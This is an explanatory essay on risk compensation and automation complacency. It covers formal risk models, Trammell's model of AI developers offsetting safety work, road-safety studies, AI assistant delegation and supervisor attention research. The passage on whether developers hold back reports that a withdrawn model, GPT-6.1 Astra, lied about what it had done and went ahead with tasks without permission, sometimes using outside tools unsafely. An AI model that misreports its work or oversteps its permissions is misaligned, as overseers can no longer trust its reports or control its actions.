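If *k* = 1, one percentage point of harm exactly cancels one percentage point of benefit. When *α* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the chosen chance of harm rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The person comes to harm 78% more often because the environment got better. But the chance of benefit rises from 0.18 to 0.32, and welfare rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Somebody who judges risks accurately and accepts more of them for a good reason is better off, even though a count of injuries would make the improvement look harmful.

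Most of that gain didn't require a higher chance of harm. If the person had stayed at a 0.09 chance of harm after the improvement, as Wilde would predict, welfare would have risen to 0.15. Only the last 0.01 came from taking more risk. Someone content with the same benefit as before could have cut the chance of harm to 0.05.

The rise in harm also depends on the formula. Raising *α* increases the reward for each extra bit of risk, so people always have an incentive to take more. An improvement that mainly rewarded careful people would encourage people to take less risk, as a cycle path with a low speed limit might.

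So far the person has judged the risk correctly. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz then assume that people take more risk than they mean to, and that the error grows as they approach a certain level. They cite studies of night drivers who sped up when lane markings made the road easier to see, and ended up driving too fast for their headlights. A person who intends to take risk *p* really takes

$$p_{\text{real}} = p + m\,e^{-(p-m)^2/\sigma^2}$$

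This version applies when *p* is below *m*. The second term is the accidental extra risk. It is largest when the intended risk equals *m*, and *σ* controls how quickly it fades below that. They set *m* = 0.125, *σ* = 0.005 and *k* = 1. Lowering *α* from 0.706 to 0.688 then has these effects, rounded to three decimals:

| | *α* = 0.706 | *α* = 0.688 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended chance of harm | 0.125 | 0.118 |
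| Real chance of harm | 0.249 | 0.139 |
| Chance of the benefit | 0.352 | 0.257 |
| Welfare | 0.103 | 0.117 |
| Welfare if the person judged risk correctly | 0.125 | 0.118 |

The worse environment makes the person aim for slightly less risk, which is enough to avoid most of the error. The real chance of harm falls by almost half. The change would reduce the welfare of a person with accurate judgment by about 0.006, but it also cuts this person's welfare loss from error from 0.021 to 0.001, so they are better off by about 0.014.

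A small deterioration helps only while *α* is between about 0.706 and 0.688, a narrow range of 2.5%. A regulator who started at 0.706 and pushed *α* below about 0.643 would leave the person worse off than at the start. The error is also oddly abrupt, since somebody who means to take a risk of 12.5% really takes 25%, while somebody who means to take 11% gets it almost exactly right. Few people are likely to misjudge risk in that way, and a 12.5% chance of harm is far above the risk of a serious crash on an ordinary trip. The example proves that a harmful-looking change can help people by their own standards, but we can't tell from it how often that happens.

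Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz think regulators have already used the idea. They give the example of a roundabout that one of them came across in southern Sweden. It had recently become smaller and harder to drive round, and they assume the change was meant to make drivers more careful. They call it a success but give no crash figures.

Correcting people's judgment seems to be a better remedy. If the person at *α* = 0.706 in the table learned the real risk, their welfare would rise to 0.125, which is more than they get from the worse environment. Making a road more awkward is worth considering only if nobody can correct drivers' judgment directly.

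### When the people taking the risk build AI

AI developers also weigh danger against reward when they decide how capable a system to release. The economist Philip Trammell models this choice in *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes chatbots more reliable, but it may also make companies comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would. Trammell doesn't claim to know whether the effect is large in AI.

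In the model, people outside a company do an amount *S* of safety work. The company then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes a catastrophe that ends humanity or turns out to be safe, and the chance of survival is

$$P = e^{-C/S}$$

More capability makes survival less likely, and more safety work makes it more likely. The company values the catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it puts on life without the AI. Its expected payoff is therefore

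$$e^{-C/S}\,(C + k)$$

A small increase in *C* raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the first at a rate of 1/*S*. The company stops where the two rates are equal, which gives *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. Putting this back into the first formula gives a survival chance of

$$P = e^{-(1 - k/S)}$$

whenever the company builds anything at all.

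If *k* is zero, the company considers life without AI as bad as extinction. The chance of survival is then 37% (1/*e*) however much safety work anyone does, because doubling *S* leads the company to double *C*. In Evans's terms, *f* is −1.

If *k* is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, safety work backfires. With very little safety work, the company would rather not build the AI, and everyone survives. More safety work makes building it worthwhile, which introduces a risk. Trammell compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and fewer planes would crash.

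Safety work raises the chance of survival only if *k* is negative, meaning that the company thinks life without AI is worse than extinction. Such a company takes enormous risks even before the safety work.

Flying did eventually become safer, which Trammell attributes to a limit on *C*. Flying a plane as recklessly as possible would gain its passengers very little, so once planes were fairly safe, there wasn't much more risk worth taking. The table below uses *k* = 10 and compares a company with no limit on *C* to one that gains nothing from raising *C* above 30. The numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates of real risk.

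| Safety work *S* | Chosen *C*, no limit | Survival | Chosen *C*, limit of 30 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 30 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 30 | 74% |
| 400 | 390 | 38% | 30 | 93% |

When there is a limit to how much a company could want, safety work backfires at first and then helps. Whether it backfires or helps depends on how far the company is below that limit.

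The results don't depend on this exact survival formula. In a reply to a comment, Trammell tries *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S* with *k* = 0, and survival is two-thirds whatever *S* is. The crucial assumption is that safety work helps the most ambitious systems most, so that extra capability adds less risk. People took more risk when *α* went up for the same reason. Safety work that mostly protects the modest system a company was going to release anyway should lead to much less compensation.

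If outsiders add their safety work after the company has settled its plans, the company can't respond and the risk falls. In practice companies respond after a delay, so even work they later cancel out reduces the risk for a while.

A company may also be wrong about how safe its systems are. If it believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, then with *k* = 0 it chooses twice the capability, and survival drops from 37% to 14%. More safety work still doesn't change survival, whether or not the company makes this mistake. It does change survival if the company misjudges what *additional* safety work achieves. Suppose survival starts at 37% and safety work then doubles. A company that thinks this lets it quadruple capability at no extra risk will do so, and survival falls to 14%. One that thinks it can raise capability by only about 40% will do that instead, and survival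 rises to 49%.

Safety work is therefore dangerous when people overrate it. Trammell advises preferring work that looks less effective than it is. A commenter on the post makes the more practical suggestion of telling people when a project has reduced risk by much less than they think.

### Whether AI developers are holding back

Another commenter doubted that safety work was leading AI companies to take more risks. It can only do so if they are holding back out of fear, and this commenter thought they were already moving about as fast as they could. That would put them at the limit in the table, where more safety work makes everyone safer. Trammell largely agreed that companies were showing little restraint at the time, but thought this might well change once AI systems offered enormous rewards along with large risks.

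OpenAI has since dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly ready model that it had planned to release in October 2026, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

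This counts against the claim that developers never hold back. If OpenAI's researchers had fixed the deception in time, the company would presumably have released a more capable model in October. So, at least in this case, safety work would have led to a more capable release.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of the strong restraint that Trammell's worst results require. Zeff calls the decision rare for a major developer, and Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. An assistant that lies about its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to drop the model even if it did not fear a catastrophe.

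The release of GPT-6 Astra is closer to the sequence in Trammell's model, because safety work came first and more capability followed. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then strengthened its protections and released what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. But the protections may have removed more risk than the new abilities added, in which case the compensation was only partial. Showing that the safety work backfired would require evidence that the new model, with its protections, was more dangerous than the one it replaced.

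Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that reasons this way will go faster when it thinks its safety measures have improved, so it matters a great deal whether it is right.

If restraint does become common, Trammell would favour safety work on systems of medium capability, or rules that require more safety and also cap capability. The commenter who doubted that companies were holding back thinks much technical safety research also helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that the most optimistic company presses ahead while the others wait.

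## What seat belts, brakes and driver assistance show about risk compensation

In theory, riskier behavior could offset none of a safety device's benefit, all of it or more than all of it, so researchers have to measure the effect. They can compare how people behave with and without the device, or count casualties among people it doesn't protect. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, for example, so if belts lead to more pedestrian deaths, the most likely reason is that drivers have become less careful.

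### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972 to study the car safety rules introduced in the 1960s, which covered seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. According to Vrolix, Peltzman used death rates from before the rules to project rates for the years after them, allowing for income, speed, alcohol, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a time trend. The rules appeared to have made no difference to the death rate. Pedestrians made up a larger share of the deaths than before, and accidents that only damaged property became more common.

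That is a feedback factor of about −1, but the projection is a weak basis for it. If the model left out anything else that raised deaths after 1965, the effect would look like careless driving. Peltzman's own summary is milder than the result's reputation, since he describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Two years later, Robertson reviewed Peltzman's assumptions, model and data and judged the conclusions unwarranted. Other researchers had found that belts and the federal standards substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. That alone doesn't refute Peltzman, who thought crashes had become more frequent, not that belts failed in a crash. But Robertson also found no empirical support for Peltzman's account of how drivers behave.

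Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs that the rules had led to extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars, so the engineering effects seemed to "swamp the behavioural responses". Adding nine years of data and a few variables changed the estimated offset from complete to small, which suggests that a single national time series can't settle how large the offset is.

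### Seat belt laws

Seat belt laws offer a better test, because governments introduced them at different times. Britain's took effect on 31 January 1983. Harvey and Durbin, whose study Vrolix describes, modelled monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984. They estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23% after the law, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They had less than two years of data after the law and did not rule out other causes. Adams had already compared vehicles the law covered with those it didn't, and also found that harm had shifted to people outside cars. Shannon and Szatmari then adjusted for how far each type of vehicle had travelled, which removed part of the shift. Dulisse later argued that both studies had underestimated the shift.

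The United States has many more seat belt laws to compare. New York passed the first in 1984, and almost every other state had followed by 1997. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) combined data on road deaths in every state with surveys of seat belt use.

In a simple comparison, places with more belt use had more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, as Peltzman would predict, but also more among people in cars. Belts clearly protect the people who wear them, so the likely explanation is that people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time, using only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. They found that a 10% rise in belt use cut deaths inside cars by about 1.3% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

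That result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The best estimate is that the 10% rise in belt use causes no extra deaths outside cars, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2.8% to a rise of about 2.0%. Roughly 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 people outside them died each year, so the rise in belt use would save about 470 people in cars. At the top of the interval, it would also cause about 100 more deaths outside them, or about a fifth of the number saved.

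*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. The main estimates show no effect on deaths among people outside cars. A few alternative estimates, including some that give populous states more weight, show an increase, so a small shift of risk to these people remains possible.

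Belt laws have saved fewer lives than officials expected. The US government estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, whereas Cohen and Einav put the figure between 1,500 and 3,000. Careless drivers are the least likely to obey a belt law, so many of the people it persuades would rarely have crashed anyway. This could explain the shortfall without risk compensation. Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, finds that actual savings match the engineering estimates once analysts allow for this. He puts *f* for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2, and suggests that a positive value could arise because buckling up reminds drivers that they might crash.

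Studies of individual drivers are less consistent. Vrolix describes an experiment in which people who had first driven a go-kart without a belt drove faster after putting one on. In a Dutch study, people who normally didn't wear belts drove faster on a motorway when the researchers made them wear one, and later showed signs of following other cars more closely. Evans cites a test-track study that found no systematic change in speed. Some new wearers probably do speed up, but too few of them, or by too little, to show clearly in the death figures.

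Adolph (2019), in *Misapplying moral hazard*, thinks economists should stop using seat belts as an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Adolph accepts that moral hazard occurs where insurance can cover a financial loss, as with houses on flood plains. But a driver wearing a belt can still be killed or disabled, and no payment fully makes up for that, so Adolph sees little reason to expect belts to make drivers more reckless. Adolph also cites Houston and Richardson (2007), who found that belt laws reduced risk-taking and made the roads safer even for motorcyclists.

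This argument counts against a large effect but doesn't exclude a small one. In Peltzman's model, drivers respond to any fall in the danger of speeding, even if much of the danger remains. Some evidence also counts against Adolph's view that moral hazard tends to vanish once people's bodies are at stake. In a study that Vrolix reviews, Cohen and Dehejia estimated that road deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. Car insurance doesn't protect drivers from injury, yet it seems to have made them less careful. The death figures are stronger evidence against a large seat belt effect than Adolph's theory is.

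### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes keep the wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Evans quotes a forecast that fitting them to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

In one of the few randomized trials in this field, researchers in Munich assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without antilock brakes. Drivers with antilock brakes had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, with no overall improvement. According to Vrolix, they also drove faster, cornered more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. Because the drivers were assigned at random, these differences are hard to attribute to reckless drivers choosing the cars with antilock brakes.

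Accounts of the trial differ on how much harm the crashes did. Evans reports that the extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so total harm fell, though by less than the engineers expected. Vrolix reports that another year of records from the same company showed no difference in severity, and that taxis with antilock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where these brakes ought to help most. The value of *f* was about −1 based on the number of crashes, but somewhere between −1 and 0 based on Evans's account of harm. Taxi drivers earn money by saving time, so they may compensate more than other drivers.

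Two other studies measured the safety margins drivers leave. On the road between Oslo and its airport, taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 for taxis without them, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. The Oslo researchers observed drivers in their usual cars, so some of the difference may reflect who drove which taxi. Evans and Herman avoided that problem by changing how fast a test car could accelerate and asking the same people to judge when they could still cross in front of an oncoming vehicle. Faster acceleration gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps.

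### Racing drivers

Racing drivers have a great deal to gain from taking risks. NASCAR, the American stock-car series, made its drivers wear a head and neck restraint, and Pope and Tollison (2010) treated this as a natural experiment in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*. According to a passage from the study in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased accidents per race.

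An earlier NASCAR study had reached a similar conclusion. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains that the researchers followed five drivers who raced between 1972 and 1998, partly to keep changes in the field of drivers from distorting the result. The five had more accidents as their cars got safer. Sobel, one of the researchers, told Insurance Journal in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that injuries would still fall because the extra recklessness was too small to cancel the protection.

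Formula One drivers may have come closer to fully offsetting safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. These results are good evidence that drivers compensate, but a poor guide to how much they do so on ordinary roads, because racing drivers have far more to gain than commuters from driving near the limit.

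### Painted crossings and bicycle helmets

Herms compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings in San Diego with 400 unpainted ones. None of the 800 had traffic lights. According to Evans, drivers hit 177 people on the painted crossings over five years and 31 on the unpainted ones. Many more people used the painted crossings, but after allowing for this, pedestrians there were still about twice as likely to be hit.

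Later studies found that the effect of painting a crossing depends on the road. Vrolix describes a comparison of 1,000 painted and 1,000 unpainted crossings in 30 American cities. On two-lane roads, paint made no significant difference. On roads with more lanes and over 10,000 vehicles a day, painted crossings had more collisions per pedestrian, and the gap grew with traffic. In a typical collision, one driver stopped, the pedestrian walked out in front of the stopped car, and a second driver hit them in the next lane. Pedestrians may check the next lane less carefully once a car has stopped for them, but the stopped car also blocks the view, so carelessness may not explain all of the difference.

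Bicycle helmets seem to produce little or no risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. Eighteen did not support the idea, three gave mixed results and two supported it. In ten studies, helmet use was associated with safer cycling. Cautious people are probably more likely to buy a helmet, which could hide some compensation, and counting studies gives weak ones as much weight as strong ones. Still, a large effect should have appeared in more than two of the 23 studies.

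### Hedlund's four conditions

People compensate for better brakes but hardly at all for helmets. Hedlund proposed an explanation in a lecture to injury-prevention researchers in 2000. As Vrolix summarizes it, people compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change what they do, and they are free to change it. A measure can affect people by changing the physical task or their sense of danger. Better brakes make driving easier, for example, and a restraint may make a crash less frightening.

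Applying the conditions takes some judgment, but they fit the results reasonably well:

| Measure | Noticed? | Effect on the person | Reason to change | Free to change? | Observed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams hidden in car doors | No | None | None | Yes | Evans expects almost none |
| Seat belts | Yes | Car handles as before | Saves a little time | Yes | Close to none |
| Bicycle helmets | Yes | Bicycle handles as before | Saves a little time | Yes | Little or none in most studies |
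| Antilock brakes on taxis | Yes | Car is easier to control | Saves paid time | Yes | No fall in crashes |
| NASCAR neck restraints | Yes | Crashes are less dangerous | Wins races | Within the rules | More crashes, far fewer serious injuries |
| Painted crossings on busy, wide roads | Yes | Crossing feels safer | Less waiting and checking | Yes | More collisions than without paint |

People notice most safety devices and are usually free to drive as they like, so whether they compensate depends mostly on how the device affects them and whether they have a reason to change their driving. Vrolix reports that other researchers found a similar pattern, with drivers compensating more for devices that help them avoid crashes, such as antilock brakes, than for devices that protect them during a crash, such as airbags. A driver can feel the brakes working on every wet bend, but may never see an airbag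 inflate.

Racing doesn't fit that pattern. NASCAR drivers crashed more with a neck restraint, even though it doesn't affect how the car handles. The Formula One study found that drivers responded more strongly when a change made crashes less deadly. Racing drivers crash often enough to care a lot about how bad a crash will be, and they have a strong reason to take advantage of any extra protection.

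Painted crossings are also hard to explain as risk compensation, because pedestrians gain so little by being careless. Pedestrians may instead be overestimating how much the paint protects them. White lines don't stop a car, so even a small loss of attention can outweigh the protection.

The conditions don't predict how large the response will be, and someone who already knows the result can usually find a motive to match it. They are more useful as a checklist before introducing a new system.

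### Cars that help with the driving

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles. It meets all four conditions because drivers switch it on themselves, it takes over part of the work, they can use it to save time, and they choose the speed.

*Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering* covers 40 drivers over about four weeks. The probability that a driver was speeding was 77% under manual control, 95% with adaptive cruise control, and 96% when a system that keeps the car in the centre of its lane was also on. Drivers who broke the limit exceeded it by an average of 7.0 mph with adaptive cruise control and 6.1 mph without it.

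A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, calculated that the faster speeds people drive with adaptive cruise control raise the risk of a fatal crash by 10%, according to Claims Journal's *Adaptive Cruise Control Raises Crash Risks, U.S. Study Finds* (2021). This figure leaves out any crashes that the system prevents by keeping a distance from the car ahead. To offset the increase, the system would have to cut the risk of a fatal crash at any given speed by about 9%, because 0.91 × 1.10 is roughly 1. Sam Monfort, who led the study, accepts that the system has some safety benefits.

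It is less clear that feeling safer made these people speed. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) describes how many drivers set a speed above the limit and leave it there. The car then holds that speed exactly, whereas a person driving manually drifts above and below the limit, even if they feel just as safe. Drivers may also switch the system on mainly when the road is clear and they want to go fast. Whatever the cause, the remedy could be for manufacturers to limit the speeds that the system accepts. That would remove Hedlund's fourth condition, at least while the system is on.

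Evidence on following distance is older and mixed. Vrolix reviews trials from the 1990s in which drivers using adaptive cruise control left shorter gaps, in a simulator and in a prototype on a motorway. Another trial found no difference in speed or distance. Results from a prototype may not carry over to production cars, because their designers decide which gaps drivers can choose from.

Systems that only give warnings leave all the driving to the person. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched every speeding ticket in Israel in 2018 to 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models. The study covered warnings for leaving the lane, for getting too close to the vehicle ahead and for nearby pedestrians. Among models whose drivers got speeding tickets, those with one of these systems had about 11% to 14% more tickets than similar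 models without it.

When Vertlib and colleagues also took parking tickets into account, as a sign of drivers who tend to break rules, the link remained only for models with many parking tickets. They conclude that safety systems make rule-breakers speed more and don't affect other drivers' speed. That is plausible, but their data describe car models, not individual drivers. People who buy a model with warnings may differ from those who buy one without, and a popular model collects more parking tickets even if its drivers are well behaved. The researchers adjusted for the number of cars of each model, which helps with the second problem but may not remove it.

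They also cite a study of everyday driving in which a collision-warning system made no difference to how often people braked hard. Another study found that older drivers drove many more hours, and longer distances, after getting a system with collision warnings. For people who had been staying at home, driving more may be the most important response, because the extra driving can raise total harm even if they drive as carefully as before. It also benefits them, since they can get to more places.

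Driver assistance still seems to prevent crashes overall. Vertlib and colleagues describe an estimate that such systems are up to about 50% less effective in practice than in ideal conditions, but could still prevent 13% to 30% of crashes. The estimate allows for technical limits and for people who don't use the systems, so compensation accounts for only part of the reduced effectiveness. There is little good evidence on whether people set out more readily in fog or snow because they expect the car to help. The IIHS study also used cars from 2016 and 2017, and drivers may respond differently to the more capable systems in newer cars.

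### Riskier tasks for AI assistants

Few studies have measured whether people give AI assistants riskier tasks as the safeguards improve, but Hedlund's conditions suggest that they would. Suppose a company adds a feature that lets users undo its assistant's changes to their files. Users will notice the feature, mistakes will do them less harm, and they can save time by checking the assistant's work less or giving it more to do. They can also choose which tasks to give it, unless an employer restricts them.

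The undo feature works well for files, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment. A user who is used to undoing mistakes might let the assistant handle emails and payments too. The danger would be greatest if users thought the feature protected them from every mistake, much as pedestrians may think a painted crossing protects them from traffic.

Usage records alone couldn't show that this was happening, because companies often improve an assistant's abilities and safeguards at the same time, and people sensibly give harder work to a more capable assistant. A trial like the one in Munich would separate the effects of the two. A company could give two randomly chosen groups the same assistant, add the undo feature for one group, and record which tasks each group delegated, what access they allowed and what went wrong. The company would have to count harm to other people as well as to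 users, since someone who receives a mistaken email hasn't chosen to rely on the assistant.

### The size of the offset and who bears it

Road studies don't support a general rule that people cancel out all of their extra safety by taking more risks. For seat belts and helmets, the best estimates of *f* are close to zero. Street lighting is an intermediate case. Vrolix describes a Norwegian study that recorded the speeds of 273,780 vehicles and found that people drove faster and reported being less alert once a road had lights. Yet lighting an unlit road reduces fatal accidents in the dark by 64% on average, so most of the benefit evidently remains. Estimates are around −1 for the taxis in Munich and for Formula One, where drivers had strong reasons to hurry. Painted crossings, which offer little physical protection, are the clearest example of a safety measure that backfires.

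The people endangered by risk compensation vary from case to case. If seat belts make drivers less careful, some of the added risk falls on people outside the car, whom the belts don't protect. Early studies of antilock brakes found the opposite. In one that Vrolix describes, cars with the brakes were involved in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but in more crashes that killed their own occupants, especially when they rolled over or left the road. The researchers suggested that drivers could now steer round obstacles, and perhaps also took more risks. At painted crossings, the pedestrians themselves get hurt. Drivers who speed with adaptive cruise control endanger themselves and the people around them.

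A safety device can also move harm to other people without making anyone careless. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be struck from behind, probably because they stopped faster than the cars behind them could.

A fall in total deaths can hide harm to bystanders. In the American figures, 35,000 people die each year inside cars and 5,000 die outside them. If a new device cut deaths inside cars by 5% and raised deaths outside them by 10%, total deaths would fall by 1,250 a year, but 500 more people who didn't have the device would die outside cars.

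## Automation complacency: how reliable systems weaken human checking

When an automated system works day after day, the people supervising it look at it less, and they only find out how little they were looking when it fails. Researchers call this automation complacency. Unlike drivers who choose to go faster because they have better brakes, these supervisors can lose safety without deciding to trade it for anything. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that ran aground after its navigation failed, believed the ship was on course and weren't taking a risk to save time.

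Automation bias is the related mistake of following a system's wrong advice when better evidence is available. A driver might follow a navigation app past a no-entry sign. People can also fail to act because a system gave no warning, as when a doctor only skims a scan that software has marked as clear. This form of automation bias overlaps with complacency because the person has stopped looking for problems themselves.

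Complacency is harder to deter than risk compensation. A fine can discourage drivers from choosing to speed, but it does little to stop their attention from drifting without their noticing.

### Why attention moves elsewhere

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered to keep a marker on target, managed the fuel and watched the engine gauges, all at the same time. Software dealt with most engine faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the constant software caught 33% of the faults it missed, and those with the varying software caught 82%.

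The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the faults whether or not the reliability varied. So constant reliability made people miss faults only when they had other work to do.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) base their explanation of complacency on this competition for limited attention. If people neglect the steering, the marker wanders off within seconds, but if they neglect the gauges, usually nothing happens, so they attend more and more to the steering. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone doesn't stop it. Parasuraman and Manzey think automation bias has a similar cause. Some people who follow wrong advice from an automated system never look at the evidence against it, and others look at it without taking it in.

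The detection rates don't apply directly to modern systems. Even at its more reliable setting, the software in the 1993 experiment missed about one engine fault in eight, and drivers of production cars have to step in far less often than that. Rarer failures probably make people less watchful, but drivers also have a much stronger reason to watch than volunteers in an experiment.

### How a more reliable system can let more failures through

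A failure does harm only if nobody catches it in time, so the number to watch is

$$\text{uncaught failures} = \text{failure rate} \times (1 - \text{share caught})$$

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and its user catches 90% of the failures. One use in 10,000 then ends in an uncaught failure. The developer improves the system so that it fails only once in 5,000 uses. If the user still caught 90% of failures, uncaught failures would drop to 0.2 in 10,000 uses. But if the user has relaxed and now catches only 40%, the rate is 1/5,000 × 0.6, or 1.2 in 10,000. Uncaught failures have risen by 20% instead of falling by the expected 80%, so Evans's feedback factor *f* is −1.25.

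To find the break-even point, write *c* for the new share caught and set the two rates equal:

$$\frac{1}{5{,}000}(1 - c) = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 0.5$$

The improvement helps only if the user still catches at least half of the failures. More generally, if a system becomes *k* times more reliable and the user used to catch a share *c*₀ of the failures, the break-even share is 1 − *k*(1 − *c*₀). The table shows this share for a few cases.

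| Share caught before | System twice as reliable | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | Always better | Always better |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Complacency can outweigh a gain in reliability only if people were already good at catching failures. Someone who missed half of them could stop checking and be no worse off with a system that fails half as often. But someone who missed only 1% is worse off with a system that fails a fifth as often if they start missing 6%.

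In the 1993 experiment, volunteers missed 67% of the faults that the software failed to catch when its reliability was constant, and 18% when its reliability varied. At those rates, the constant software would have had to miss only about 27% as many faults as the varying software for the same number to go uncaught by the volunteers.

People can also catch a smaller share of failures without paying less attention. Developers tend to fix the common, obvious failures first, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot.

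Users are unlikely to learn this from experience. Someone who uses the improved system twice a day will see it fail about once every seven years, and on all the other days, not checking causes no problems.

### Drivers who supervise their cars

Cars with partial automation (Level 2) combine adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

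The most widely reported evidence of complacency in partially automated cars comes from a month-long trial with 20 volunteers by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) now carries a correction. The researchers found errors in how they had coded the video of the Volvo drivers, so they recoded all of it. They dropped the ten Range Rover drivers because that footage hadn't gone through the same checks. The corrected results cover only the ten Volvo drivers. After a month with partial automation, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

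These are large changes, but they don't measure attention directly. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took their hands off the wheel, and a driver with their hands in their lap may still be watching the road. The multiples also don't show how common the behaviour became, since 17 times a very small number can still be small.

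Drivers using adaptive cruise control alone were no more disengaged than when they drove manually, and sometimes less. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, because a driver who still has to steer can't neglect the road for long.

In a simulator experiment in Japan, 55 people with no hands-on experience of partial driving automation supervised it for 15 minutes. Their trust rose over the session, and people whose trust rose more tended to report somewhat more mind-wandering, though changes in trust accounted for only about 9% of the differences in mind-wandering (r = 0.30). At the end, the car ahead braked hard and an alert signaled the driver to take over. Most people reacted within about three seconds, but one took nearly 23.

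### Evidence that supervising is harder work than driving

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) at the University of Utah got results that seem to contradict the Volvo trial. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, they tested 30 people who were new to partial automation. Each drove on two interstate highways, with and without the automation, both before and after six to eight weeks of commuting in the car. Every few seconds a device on the driver's forearm buzzed, and the driver pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their minds are busy with something else.

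| Average response time in milliseconds | First test | After 6 to 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight highway, manual driving | 431 | 419 |
| Straight highway, partial automation | 476 | 439 |
| Mountain highway, manual driving | 435 | 434 |
| Mountain highway, partial automation | 483 | 479 |

Drivers reacted more slowly with the automation on. Strayer and colleagues conclude that supervising the car took more mental effort than driving it, and that drivers may have paid more attention to the road. With practice, the difference in reaction time shrank from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight highway but hardly changed on the mountain highway.

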